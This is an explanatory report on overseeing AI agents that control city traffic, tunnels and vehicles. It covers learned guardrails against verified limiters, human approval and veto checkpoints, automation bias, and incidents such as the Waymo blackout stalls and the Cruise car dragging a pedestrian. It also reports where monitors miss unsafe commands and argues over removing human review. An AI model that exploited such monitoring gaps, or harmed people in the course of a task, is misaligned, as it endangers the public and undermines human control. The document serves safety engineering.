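Software companies often use "guardrail" to mean a program that classifies a language model's output and refuses whatever looks unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is a poor response when something is already moving. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and the guardrail only blocks its next command, the car hits the obstacle. They trained a guardrail called ReGuard to replace the unsafe action with one that leads back to safety.

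In the main test, a simulated car had to reach the right side of a small map without hitting two round obstacles or leaving the road. It moved at a constant speed, so it could not brake. At each step, the model read a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It learned by trial and error in the simulator, where its score depended on how close the car came to crashing, both on the next step and later.

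The researchers first let each model choose every steering action.

| Model | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller with exact simulator data | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard came much closer to the reference controller than the far larger general-purpose models did. But those models were not trained for the task, and newer ones may do better, so the comparison mainly shows the value of training on consequences.

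In a second test, ReGuard monitored three other agents and intervened only when it predicted a failure. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any other guardrail tested. A guardrail based on LlamaGuard responded to danger by stopping the simulation, which a real car cannot do. It had the lowest failure rate because a run that stops early cannot end in a crash, but its agents reached the goal no more often than they did without a guardrail.

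Adding a recovery policy to this competing method did not help much either. Its monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, so its warnings often came too late for recovery. The train has the same problem if its monitor gives a warning at 300 metres but the train needs 703 metres to stop.

#### Why a learned guardrail is not a verified limiter

Pandya and colleagues say that ReGuard has no formal guarantees and that they are not proposing that language models drive cars. ReGuard's monitor flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the system's own recovery would fail, and a train protection system that missed the other 44% would never enter service.

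Engineers can state exactly what a verified limiter guarantees and which assumptions the guarantee needs, such as a minimum braking rate. The guarantee holds whenever those assumptions do, even in situations nobody tested. For a learned guardrail, developers can only report how often it succeeded in the situations they tried. The guardrail may do worse on a different road, and nobody can read its rules to find out why. A second language model that reviews the agent's commands has the same limitations, however many errors it catches.

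The city should not count a learned guardrail as the limiter, but a guardrail placed in front of a verified limiter can still correct poor commands before the limiter has to intervene. It could also serve as the backup in the design by Mehmood and colleagues, in which a separate check decides whether to trust the recovery the guardrail proposes.

### Evidence from other critical systems

Other industries testing AI agents have reached a similar arrangement. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It finds that the most credible deployments in all four fields give agents bounded autonomy. In power systems, for example, the language model interprets an engineer's request, and conventional software calculates how electricity will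 flow. One system, Grid-Agent, tests each proposed fix in isolation and can undo it before accepting it.

The review calls this the strongest evidence it found that unrestricted autonomy is not yet viable in critical infrastructure. The agreement between such different fields is impressive, but it shows what careful engineers choose to build, and most of the systems ran on simulations or test cases. There is no comparable group of unrestricted agents, so the evidence does not show how many accidents the limits prevented. The review covers vehicles but not the control of railways, airspace or city traffic.

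Sabir and colleagues also favour bounded agents in transport, but none of the studies they reviewed provided substantial evidence about robustness and failure. The case for limiters in transport therefore rests mainly on the long record of interlocking and train protection, and on the mathematics.

Al-Refai and colleagues warn against relying too much on a limiter. Designers of robots and vehicles rarely report how often the agent proposes something unsafe, or how the limiter performs in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the city's limiter misses one dangerous command in every 1,000. If the agent proposes ten dangerous commands a day, one will get through about every 100 days, compared with about every 83 years if it proposes one a month. Because the risk depends on how often the agent proposes dangerous commands, the city should count the commands the limiter blocks and treat a rising number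 as a fault in the agent.

### What a limiter can miss

A limiter enforces only the rules that someone wrote. Suppose a lorry breaks down in the tunnel and starts leaking fuel. The agent closes the lorry's lane and keeps the other one open. If nobody included leaking fuel in the hazard analysis, the limiter allows this because the open lane is empty, and traffic drives past the fuel. After each incident or near miss, the city should check whether the limiter had a rule that covered it.

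The rules also depend on a model of the equipment, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from its model. If wet leaves reduce the train's braking from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s², it needs 960 metres to stop instead of 703. A limiter still set for 0.7 m/s² will let the train reach the signal at about 58 km/h.

Bad data can defeat a limiter even when its rules and its model are right. If the agent and the limiter read the same frozen camera, both will treat the lane as empty. MCAS similarly depended on a single sensor. If a camera gives a false picture in one of every 1,000 incidents, a limiter that shares it offers no protection in that one. If the limiter has its own sensor with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one of every million incidents. Two cameras are unlikely to be independent because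 smoke would blind both, so radar is a better choice for the second sensor.

Missing data can be just as dangerous. On the Cambrian Coast line, the onboard equipment could not enforce speed restrictions that had never reached it. If a data source sends nothing, a limiter should treat that as a fault, not as a sign that there are no restrictions.

#### Commands that are safe only one at a time

Commands that each pass their own check can still cause harm together. Suppose ten junctions feed the road to a tunnel that can carry 3,000 vehicles an hour, and the limiter at each junction allows up to 400 an hour towards it. If all ten junctions reach their limit, they send 4,000 vehicles an hour, and the queue grows by 1,000 an hour. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the same problem in groups of agents, where each agent may look reasonable alone while the group behaves unsafely.

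*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* deals with this through contracts between the parts of a system. Each part guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others meet stated assumptions, and engineers check that the guarantees together make the whole system safe. In the example, each junction could guarantee to send no more than 300 vehicles an hour. This is safe, but it wastes capacity when one junction is busy and the others are quiet. A limiter that counts the total could share capacity better, but it would need working detectors and data links at all ten junctions.

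### Needless interventions

A cautious limiter will sometimes block a harmless command. If engineers set train protection for wet leaves all year, it will brake trains 257 metres too early on dry days. A Simplex design can also restrict the agent more than necessary, because it can give the agent only as much freedom as the verified backup can cover. Jäger and colleagues try to ease this restriction by preparing several backups and choosing between them as conditions change. In their tests on path tracking for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

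Even a limiter with a small error rate can block far more safe commands than dangerous ones. Suppose an agent issues 500 commands a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the limiter wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones. It will block about ten safe commands a day and one dangerous command every two days. Operators will see about 20 needless interventions for each useful one and will soon want to switch the limiter off.

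Frequent interventions can also be justified. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, ReGuard advised a simulated driver. It intervened in 62% of steps, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The researchers note that a good guardrail must intervene often when the agent is weak. But a city should take an agent out of service if it needs correcting that often.

The city should review blocked commands every week and adjust rules that block commands needlessly, after checking each change against the hazard analysis. If operators need an override, it should apply to one command at a time and leave a record. Switching off the whole limiter should also switch off the agent's authority to act, so staff who are tired of the interruptions can go back to operating the tunnel themselves but can't leave the agent running without the limiter.

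### Commands with no simple rule

A limiter works best when engineers can define safety in measurable terms, such as a distance or a permitted combination of lights. Rerouting is much harder to limit this way. Software can check that an aircraft's new route avoids closed airspace and leaves enough fuel, but it can't easily check whether a gap between two storms will still be there in half an hour, or whether the controllers along the route can handle another 20 aircraft.

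Road diversions raise similar difficulties. When the tunnel closes, the agent might send lorries down a street that is wide enough and has no weight limit, but where a school is about to let its pupils out. The city could add a rule about school hours, but the next problem might be a street market or a funeral. A longer list of rules would catch more of these cases, but it would be harder to verify and would block more good routes.

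The limiter is still useful here because it can reject routes that are clearly impossible or illegal. It can't show that the remaining routes are safe, so the agent should recommend a diversion and leave the decision to an operator who knows the streets.

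## Placing human checkpoints that fit the time available

The city has left its operators some decisions that no simple rule covers, such as which streets lorries should use when the tunnel closes. An operator can make such a decision well only with enough time to look into it and few other decisions waiting. At a checkpoint, a named person must approve, or can veto, a command before it takes effect. Putting a checkpoint on every command can cause harmful delays. In San Francisco in December 2025, a checkpoint meant as a precaution left robotaxis standing at dark traffic lights while they waited for an answer.

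### Approval, veto and supervision

Under approval, the agent proposes a command and a person must accept it before it takes effect. The FAA's SMART works this way. Approval suits commands that can safely wait. While an operator checks the cameras before reopening a tunnel lane, the lane stays closed, and a slow answer only lengthens the queue. Approval is a poor choice for urgent commands, because someone may be hurt while the agent waits.

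Under a veto, the command takes effect after a set delay unless a person stops it. Operators have less to do because they act only when they disagree. A veto works when the delay does little harm and the city can tolerate an occasional wrong command that nobody checked.

Under supervision, the command takes effect at once, and a person watches the results and can stop or reverse the command. This works only if harm develops slowly and the reversal is quick. Supervision is not a checkpoint, because the person can intervene only after the command takes effect. Both veto and supervision still count as direct action.

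The choice matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose the operator takes a ten-minute phone call. Under approval, proposals wait up to ten minutes. Under a veto with a two-minute delay, every command from the first eight minutes of the call takes effect unseen. Under supervision, a mistake made at the start of the call can grow for ten minutes before the operator notices it. The city has to decide which of these outcomes it can accept for each command.

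### Does the person have enough time?

A person's response has four parts. Detection is noticing that something needs attention, and it includes any time a request spends waiting in a queue. Understanding means working out what is happening on the road. Then come the decision and its execution, which lasts until the equipment has responded and the danger has stopped growing. A person can prevent the harm only if

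detection + understanding + decision + execution < time budget

The city should use slow responses from a busy shift in this sum, since typical times can mislead, as they did with MCAS.

If a command needs human approval before it runs, a wrong command has no effect while it waits, so the reviewer's deadline is when a correct command would have to take effect. When commands run unless someone vetoes them, the city sets the deadline by choosing how long to delay each command.

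The table applies the test to three of the agent's commands, with invented times.

| Command | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Execution | Total | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the signal plan near the tunnel (supervision) | 3 min | 1 min | 30 s | 3 min | 7 min 30 s | 10 min |
| Raise the ring-road speed limit (veto) | 30 s | 45 s | 15 s | 5 s | 95 s | 2 min |
| Close a tunnel lane (approval) | 5 s | 10 s | 3 s | 2 s | 20 s | 11 s |

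In the first row, a bad signal plan makes the queue outside the tunnel grow by 60 metres a minute, and the queue starts 600 metres from the tunnel exit. An operator who reacts to a queue alarm can restore the old plan with about 150 metres to spare. Supervision is reasonable here because the limiter would switch to the fixed-time plan before a further three-minute delay, such as a phone call, used up that margin.

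There is time for a human to check a speed limit change because the city can choose how long to delay it. If operators need longer than two minutes, the city can make the delay three, and drivers will go slightly slower for another minute. In fog, the city should require approval instead, because a command that operators miss could kill someone, and keeping the lower limit delays drivers very little.

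An operator doesn't have time to approve the closure of a tunnel lane. The hazard analysis calls for the lane to close within 20 seconds of a car stopping in it. The model may take nine of those seconds to answer, which leaves 11 for an operator who needs 20 to respond. A veto doesn't solve this, because a delay long enough for the operator to use it would be too long for the driver of the stopped car. The city can let the agent close the lane directly, with the limiter checking the neighbouring lane, or give the job to a conventional detector. Sending the command to an operator first would satisfy a policy that a human approves everything, but the lane would stay open past the 20-second limit with the car still in it.

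### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. The worker gives information or advice and does not drive the car.

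Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the state regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and answers slowed. A car that has asked for confirmation waits for an answer, so some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back.

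*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late, and that at about 5:40 another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The delay therefore affected both the cars waiting for an answer and the people waiting for a car to be moved.

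At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine. She confirmed at 8:24 p.m. that all the reported locations were clear, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

The two sides disagree about when the trouble began. The city's emergency director told a hearing in March that problems with the cars started almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Firefighters also found a Waymo car in their way at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. The city's filing does not explain why that car had stopped, so the stop may have been unrelated to the checkpoint.

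#### How many cars stopped, and for how long?

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that this total includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes, so nobody can tell from it how many cars were waiting for a remote worker. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. Its summary also describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars.

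Waymo was slow to release even these figures. On 9 January its representative declined to give the regulator the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the number three weeks later, but it has still not said how long the cars waited for answers, which an outsider would most need to know to judge the checkpoint.

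#### What Waymo changed

Waymo says an alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark. At the March hearing, a Waymo director said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also said at the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

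These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but there is little public evidence of how they perform in another large blackout. Waymo acted earlier in a flood on 18 November 2026 than it had in the blackout. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m. At least two cars still got stuck, one of them blocking a flooded intersection. The flood did not test how Waymo's cars now handle a few thousand dark signals.

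#### Koopman's and Smith's criticisms

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because the company could not help so many cars at once, Fortune reports. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, and later said that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle one, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

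Waymo's timeline supports much of this, since 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. The company told the March hearing that it did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations and because the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. The first reason is reasonable for passengers already in a car, but it does not explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones.

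Before Waymo had published its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labelled them speculation. The outage might have cut the wireless link, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Some experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also suspected lost mobile coverage, but Waymo later blamed the surge in requests.

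Smith's other suggestion, that a badly managed queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would, has held up better. He had seen companies in this industry with inadequate systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one car is blocking three others, answering the three first doesn't get any of them moving. Waymo has not said how it ordered its queue that evening, but its new triage system suggests that the old arrangement needed improvement.

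Smith also argues that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help, which a human driver would not do, it may not deserve the level of automation its maker claims. If he is right, what a car does while waiting matters as much as how quickly someone answers.

### How a queue of requests can stop a fleet

A hypothetical fleet shows why the trouble began so suddenly. It has 300 cars and four reviewers, who each take 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer eight requests a minute, or 480 an hour.

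On a normal day, each car sends a help request once every two hours, and the fleet's 150 requests an hour use 31% of the reviewers' capacity. Cars rarely wait, so a manager might reasonably conclude that four reviewers are more than enough.

Then the power fails, and each car needs help once every ten minutes of driving. At first all 300 cars are moving and send 30 requests a minute, while the reviewers answer eight. The queue grows by 22 cars a minute. As more cars stop, fewer are left to send new requests, so the queue eventually settles. This happens when the moving cars send exactly as many requests as the reviewers can answer:

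moving cars / 10 = 8 requests a minute

So 80 cars are moving and 220 are waiting. At eight answers a minute, a car that joins the queue waits about 27 minutes. It then drives for ten minutes on average before it needs another answer.

The fleet reaches this state quickly, with about 110 cars waiting after seven minutes and about 139 after ten. A manager who takes 55 minutes to act, the time between the surge and the suspension in San Francisco, will find the queue at nearly its full length. An alert on the number of requests is therefore much more useful than a complaint from the fire service. Suspending the service does not empty the queue, because cars on their way home still encounter dark signals and send requests. That may partly explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides.

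Doubling the number of reviewers to eight leaves 160 cars moving and 140 waiting nearly nine minutes each. The fleet would need 15 reviewers to keep up, and the extra reviewers would have almost nothing to do on a normal day. Poor queue management lengthens the wait. If a quarter of the requests are duplicates, four reviewers give only six useful answers a minute, and 240 cars wait 40 minutes each.

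The invented fleet has 75 cars per reviewer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. That count, from February 2026, includes workers with other duties, and not every car is on the road at once, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. The rate of requests matters just as much, but nobody outside the companies knows it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven refused to say how often their remote staff step in.

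The checkpoint in this example is mistakenly designed for requests that arrive independently. In a blackout, one cause produces hundreds of requests at once, and nearly all of them need the same answer. A single decision to treat every dark signal in the area as a four-way stop would replace most of the individual reviews, and Waymo has adopted something close to this. Because a mistake in that decision would affect the whole fleet, someone should spend more than 30 seconds on it.

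The traffic centre could have the same problem with only one operator. Suppose a storm knocks out road detectors and the agent proposes 60 signal changes in ten minutes, each needing approval. If each takes a minute to review, the operator will decide on the last one 50 minutes after the agent proposed it, and the traffic will have changed by then. The operator could make a faster and better decision on a single proposal to return the whole district to its fixed-time plans.

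### Do reviewers catch the errors?

A reviewer with enough time can still approve a wrong command. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump of its pointer. They began missing more of the jumps within the first half-hour. An operator watching an agent that is nearly always right has a similar job.

People also check less when a machine has already given an answer, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. All the students had the same instrument information, but some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

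A steady record of success can make this worse. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did several flight tasks while automation handled another. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Reviewers may therefore be less able to catch an agent's first serious mistake if it has behaved perfectly for a month.

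The experiment closest to control room conditions is Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), which tested air traffic controllers with an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The aid helped when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, controllers did worse than they had without it. Professional training therefore does not remove the problem. None of these experiments involved a language model, whose fluent explanation for a wrong command might make a reviewer even more trusting.

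#### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The crash remains one of the clearest cases of supervision failing, although it is dated as evidence about driving technology.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

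On paper, the operator had enough time to intervene, but she failed to detect the hazard because she was not watching. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, the habit of trusting a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. It could check recordings of its operators but rarely did.

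A city that has one operator watch an agent's command log for an eight-hour shift would be relying on the same kind of attention. Shorter turns at the screen, other useful work between alerts and a display that highlights unusual commands would help more than telling the operator to concentrate.

#### A wrong answer about a school bus

Reviewers can also introduce errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, injuring no one.

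The car had correctly stopped, but the worker's wrong answer at the checkpoint led it to pass the bus illegally. In fairness to the worker, five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered wrongly, and one incident can't show how often remote staff make such mistakes.

This incident weakens the companies' assurance to Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office's report cites it as a reason for doubt. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what it clearly detects, such as a path through a cyclist. But it usually requests advice because its own assessment is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. In the city's case, a limiter should therefore check commands an operator has approved as well as those the agent sends alone.

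#### What the error rate does to 500 commands a day

Suppose an agent issues 500 commands a day, 1% of them are wrong, and an operator reviews them all. An operator who catches 90% of the five daily errors will miss one every two days on average, while one who catches 60% will miss two a day.

The operator will also see 99 good commands for every bad one, which tends to dull attention. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take more than four hours a day. Operators who get bored or fall behind will speed up, and the 90% may drift towards 60% without anyone noticing, because a missed error shows up only when something goes wrong on the road.

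A second reviewer who also caught 90% of errors, independently of the first, would cut the uncaught errors to one every 20 days. But two people looking at the same screen are rarely independent, and each may rely on the other. The second reviewer should start from the camera picture instead of the agent's summary.

### The dispute over taking people out of the loop

In May 2026, Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, argued that the department would have to remove human review from some of its work. Otherwise, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

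Saini was talking about the agency that oversees trucking companies, though quoted alone the remark sounds like a proposal to let AI run trains. The agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year and suspects it misses many fraudulent carriers. Saini wanted agents to request documents from carriers and take over other low-risk tasks. He added that the government has to be able to explain its decisions, and that only "benign decisions" need to go to an agent. If an agent asks a trucking company for the wrong form, someone can withdraw the request the next day.

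An opinion article on Mondaq argues that the most advanced agents now work too fast, and with too much data, for a person to follow them and act in time. It proposes that machines monitor the agents and warn people, who would be above the loop instead of in it. However, it also says that much of this monitoring technology is immature, and recommends high-consequence agents only to very experienced teams with a compelling reason to use them.

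Waymo's response to the blackout is a better example for this side because it comes from real vehicles. The company removed the human check at dark signals in marked regions after those checks had helped block the streets. The experiments on automation bias also support this side, since a reviewer who approves nearly everything adds delay but little safety.

By contrast, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that remote staff are there for when the system does not respond as it should. She wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco's agencies similarly ask for emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows. Melody Bell of the US Department of Energy went further, telling the conference at which Saini spoke that "we'll never take the human being out of the equation", although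 she too was talking about office work.

People also notice things that no rule covers. An operator who sees fuel running from a lorry in the tunnel will close both lanes, even if the agent and its limiter would leave the empty one open. When a command causes a death, the public will also want to know who was responsible.

The disagreement shrinks when each command is considered separately. The people who want to remove human approval are right about closing a tunnel lane, where approval protects nobody because the limiter can respond in time and the operator cannot. They are wrong about choosing a diversion, since the operator has minutes to decide and knows about the school and the street market. Removing a reviewer is safe only when something else does the reviewer's job. If nothing else can and the human is too slow, it is better to give the agent fewer commands. Some laws require human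 oversight regardless.

### Choosing which commands get a checkpoint

The city can work through its list of commands with a few rules.

- **Start with the worst outcome.** A command deserves a checkpoint if its worst version could kill someone or cannot be undone, and no limiter can judge it well. Reopening a tunnel lane and sending lorries through side streets both qualify. Adjusting a green time by ten seconds does not.
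- **Time real operators on a busy shift.** If their slow responses do not fit the time available, the checkpoint does not count as a safeguard. The city then needs a limiter, a conventional controller or an agent without that command.
- **Decide what silence should mean.** If doing nothing is safer than a wrong command, require approval. If a short delay is harmless and a mistake is cheap, a veto will do. If the command is easy to reverse and harm builds slowly, supervision is enough.
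- **Plan for the worst hour.** Staff should work out how many requests one power cut, flood or failed detector network could trigger. Requests with the same answer should become one decision, limited to a stated area and period.
- **Watch the queue itself.** An alarm should sound when requests rise or answers slow down, and someone on duty must have the authority to suspend the agent without asking a manager first.
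- **Give reviewers their own evidence.** An operator deciding whether to reopen a lane should see the live camera before the agent's recommendation, and should be able to answer "I can't tell". That answer must keep the lane closed.
- **Measure what reviewers catch.** The city can mix known errors into practice sessions, where no command can reach the equipment. If operators miss four in ten, it should redesign the task or stop relying on it.

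Under these rules, the invented agent might need approval for ten commands a day, and operators could veto perhaps 20 speed-limit changes. The other 470 commands, nearly all small signal changes, would take effect immediately, with the limiter checking them and an operator watching the traffic. At two minutes each, the ten approvals would take 20 minutes of the operator's day, compared with more than four hours for a quick look at all 500 commands.

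## Choosing what happens when the agent, the link or the reviewer fails

About 470 of the agent's 500 daily commands now take effect without human approval. The city's signals therefore depend on software that can crash, lose its connection or start sending nonsense. The operator who reviews commands can also fall ill or leave the desk. For each of these failures, the city needs a fallback, a behaviour the system switches to. A fallback can hurt people if it starts at the wrong moment. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over as a safety measure while she was trapped underneath.

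### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Equipment is fail-safe if a fault puts it in a state that does no harm. A railway signal, for example, stays green only while its relay receives current, so a broken wire turns it red. Drivers also treat an unlit signal as red.

This works only if a harmless state is within reach. A train can usually stop safely, but an aircraft at 10,000 metres has no safe state until it lands. It has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well, long enough to reach safety. Airliners carry several flight computers and power sources for this reason. The extra equipment is expensive, and it helps only if one fault can't disable all of it.

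Makers of automated vehicles aim for a "minimal risk condition" when a car can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A car stopped in a fast lane at night may therefore qualify.

Many designs choose between several fallbacks, depending on what still works. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, described five degraded states in documents it filed with a Californian regulator. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. With a worse one, it finished its trip and returned to the depot. In the third state it pulled over at the roadside, and in the fourth it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If it had lost its main driving functions altogether, it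 stopped quickly in its lane. This approach is sensible because a car that can still see and steer can find a better place to stop, but it requires the car to assess correctly how much it can still do.

### Why no single fallback suits every vehicle

Designers have four basic options, and each is dangerous somewhere.

| | Stop | Hold the last command | Return to a fixed plan | Hand over to a person |
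|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train in a tunnel | Usually safe, but not if the train is on fire | Safe until the next signal or speed restriction | Run slowly to the next station | Quick with a driver on board, slow without one |
| Car at a junction | May block other traffic or an ambulance | May hit a crossing car within seconds | Clear the junction, then stop | Remote staff can advise if the link works |
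| Aircraft in flight | Impossible | Safe for a few minutes in clear airspace | Fly a stored route and land | Pilots need time to understand the fault |
| Ship in a channel | Takes a long time, and steering weakens | Runs aground at the next bend | Follow a stored track if the position data is good | Quick only if the crew is already on the bridge |

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a train that has lost its data link. But if a train catches fire in a tunnel, stopping there may mean passengers have to walk out through smoke, so many railways tell drivers to continue to the next station if the train can still move.

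A car that loses its link halfway across a junction at 30 km/h is covering about eight metres a second, so it can't hold its last command for long. It should clear the junction using its own sensors and stop on the far side, which is possible only if those sensors don't depend on the link.

Holding the last command is more reasonable for an aircraft in level flight, at least until it nears high ground or other traffic. A drone that loses its radio link commonly flies a stored route instead. Air traffic controllers need to know that route in advance to keep other aircraft out of the drone's way.

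When control fails, a ship in a channel may be in danger whether it holds its last heading or cuts its engine. At ten knots it covers about 310 metres a minute. If its heading is ten degrees off the line of the channel, it moves about 54 metres sideways in that minute, which may be enough to put it aground. Cutting the engine makes the ship harder to steer, because a rudder needs water flowing past it to work. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six road workers. AI did not cause the accident, but an agent that shut down a ship's engine as a precaution could create the same danger.

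The right choice can also change within a single trip, since a burning train should stop at once if it is in the open. So engineers have to choose fallbacks in advance for each kind of fault and place.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

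Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, reconstructed what happened next. The car braked but hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and stood still for less than a tenth of a second. Then it began to pull over, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the speed during the pullover as 7 mph. She suffered severe injuries.

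The car's response depended on the type of collision. Its software was set to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to move to the outermost lane after a side collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

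The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But a second error, a wrong label on the edge of that lane in the car's map, kept the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop.

A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

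Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault, so this was another accident in which the parts worked as designed. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

According to Exponent's summary, the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. Koopman, using figures from the same analysis, argues that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. In either case, the fallback alone caused the dragging.

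#### Should the car have waited?

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified, despite public pressure to keep traffic moving. He suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that moved on so quickly.

Waiting is a good rule after a car hits a person, because such collisions are rare and moving the car can do far more harm than blocking a lane. The rule works poorly at dark traffic lights, where many cars may need remote staff at the same time, as happened in the December 2025 blackout.

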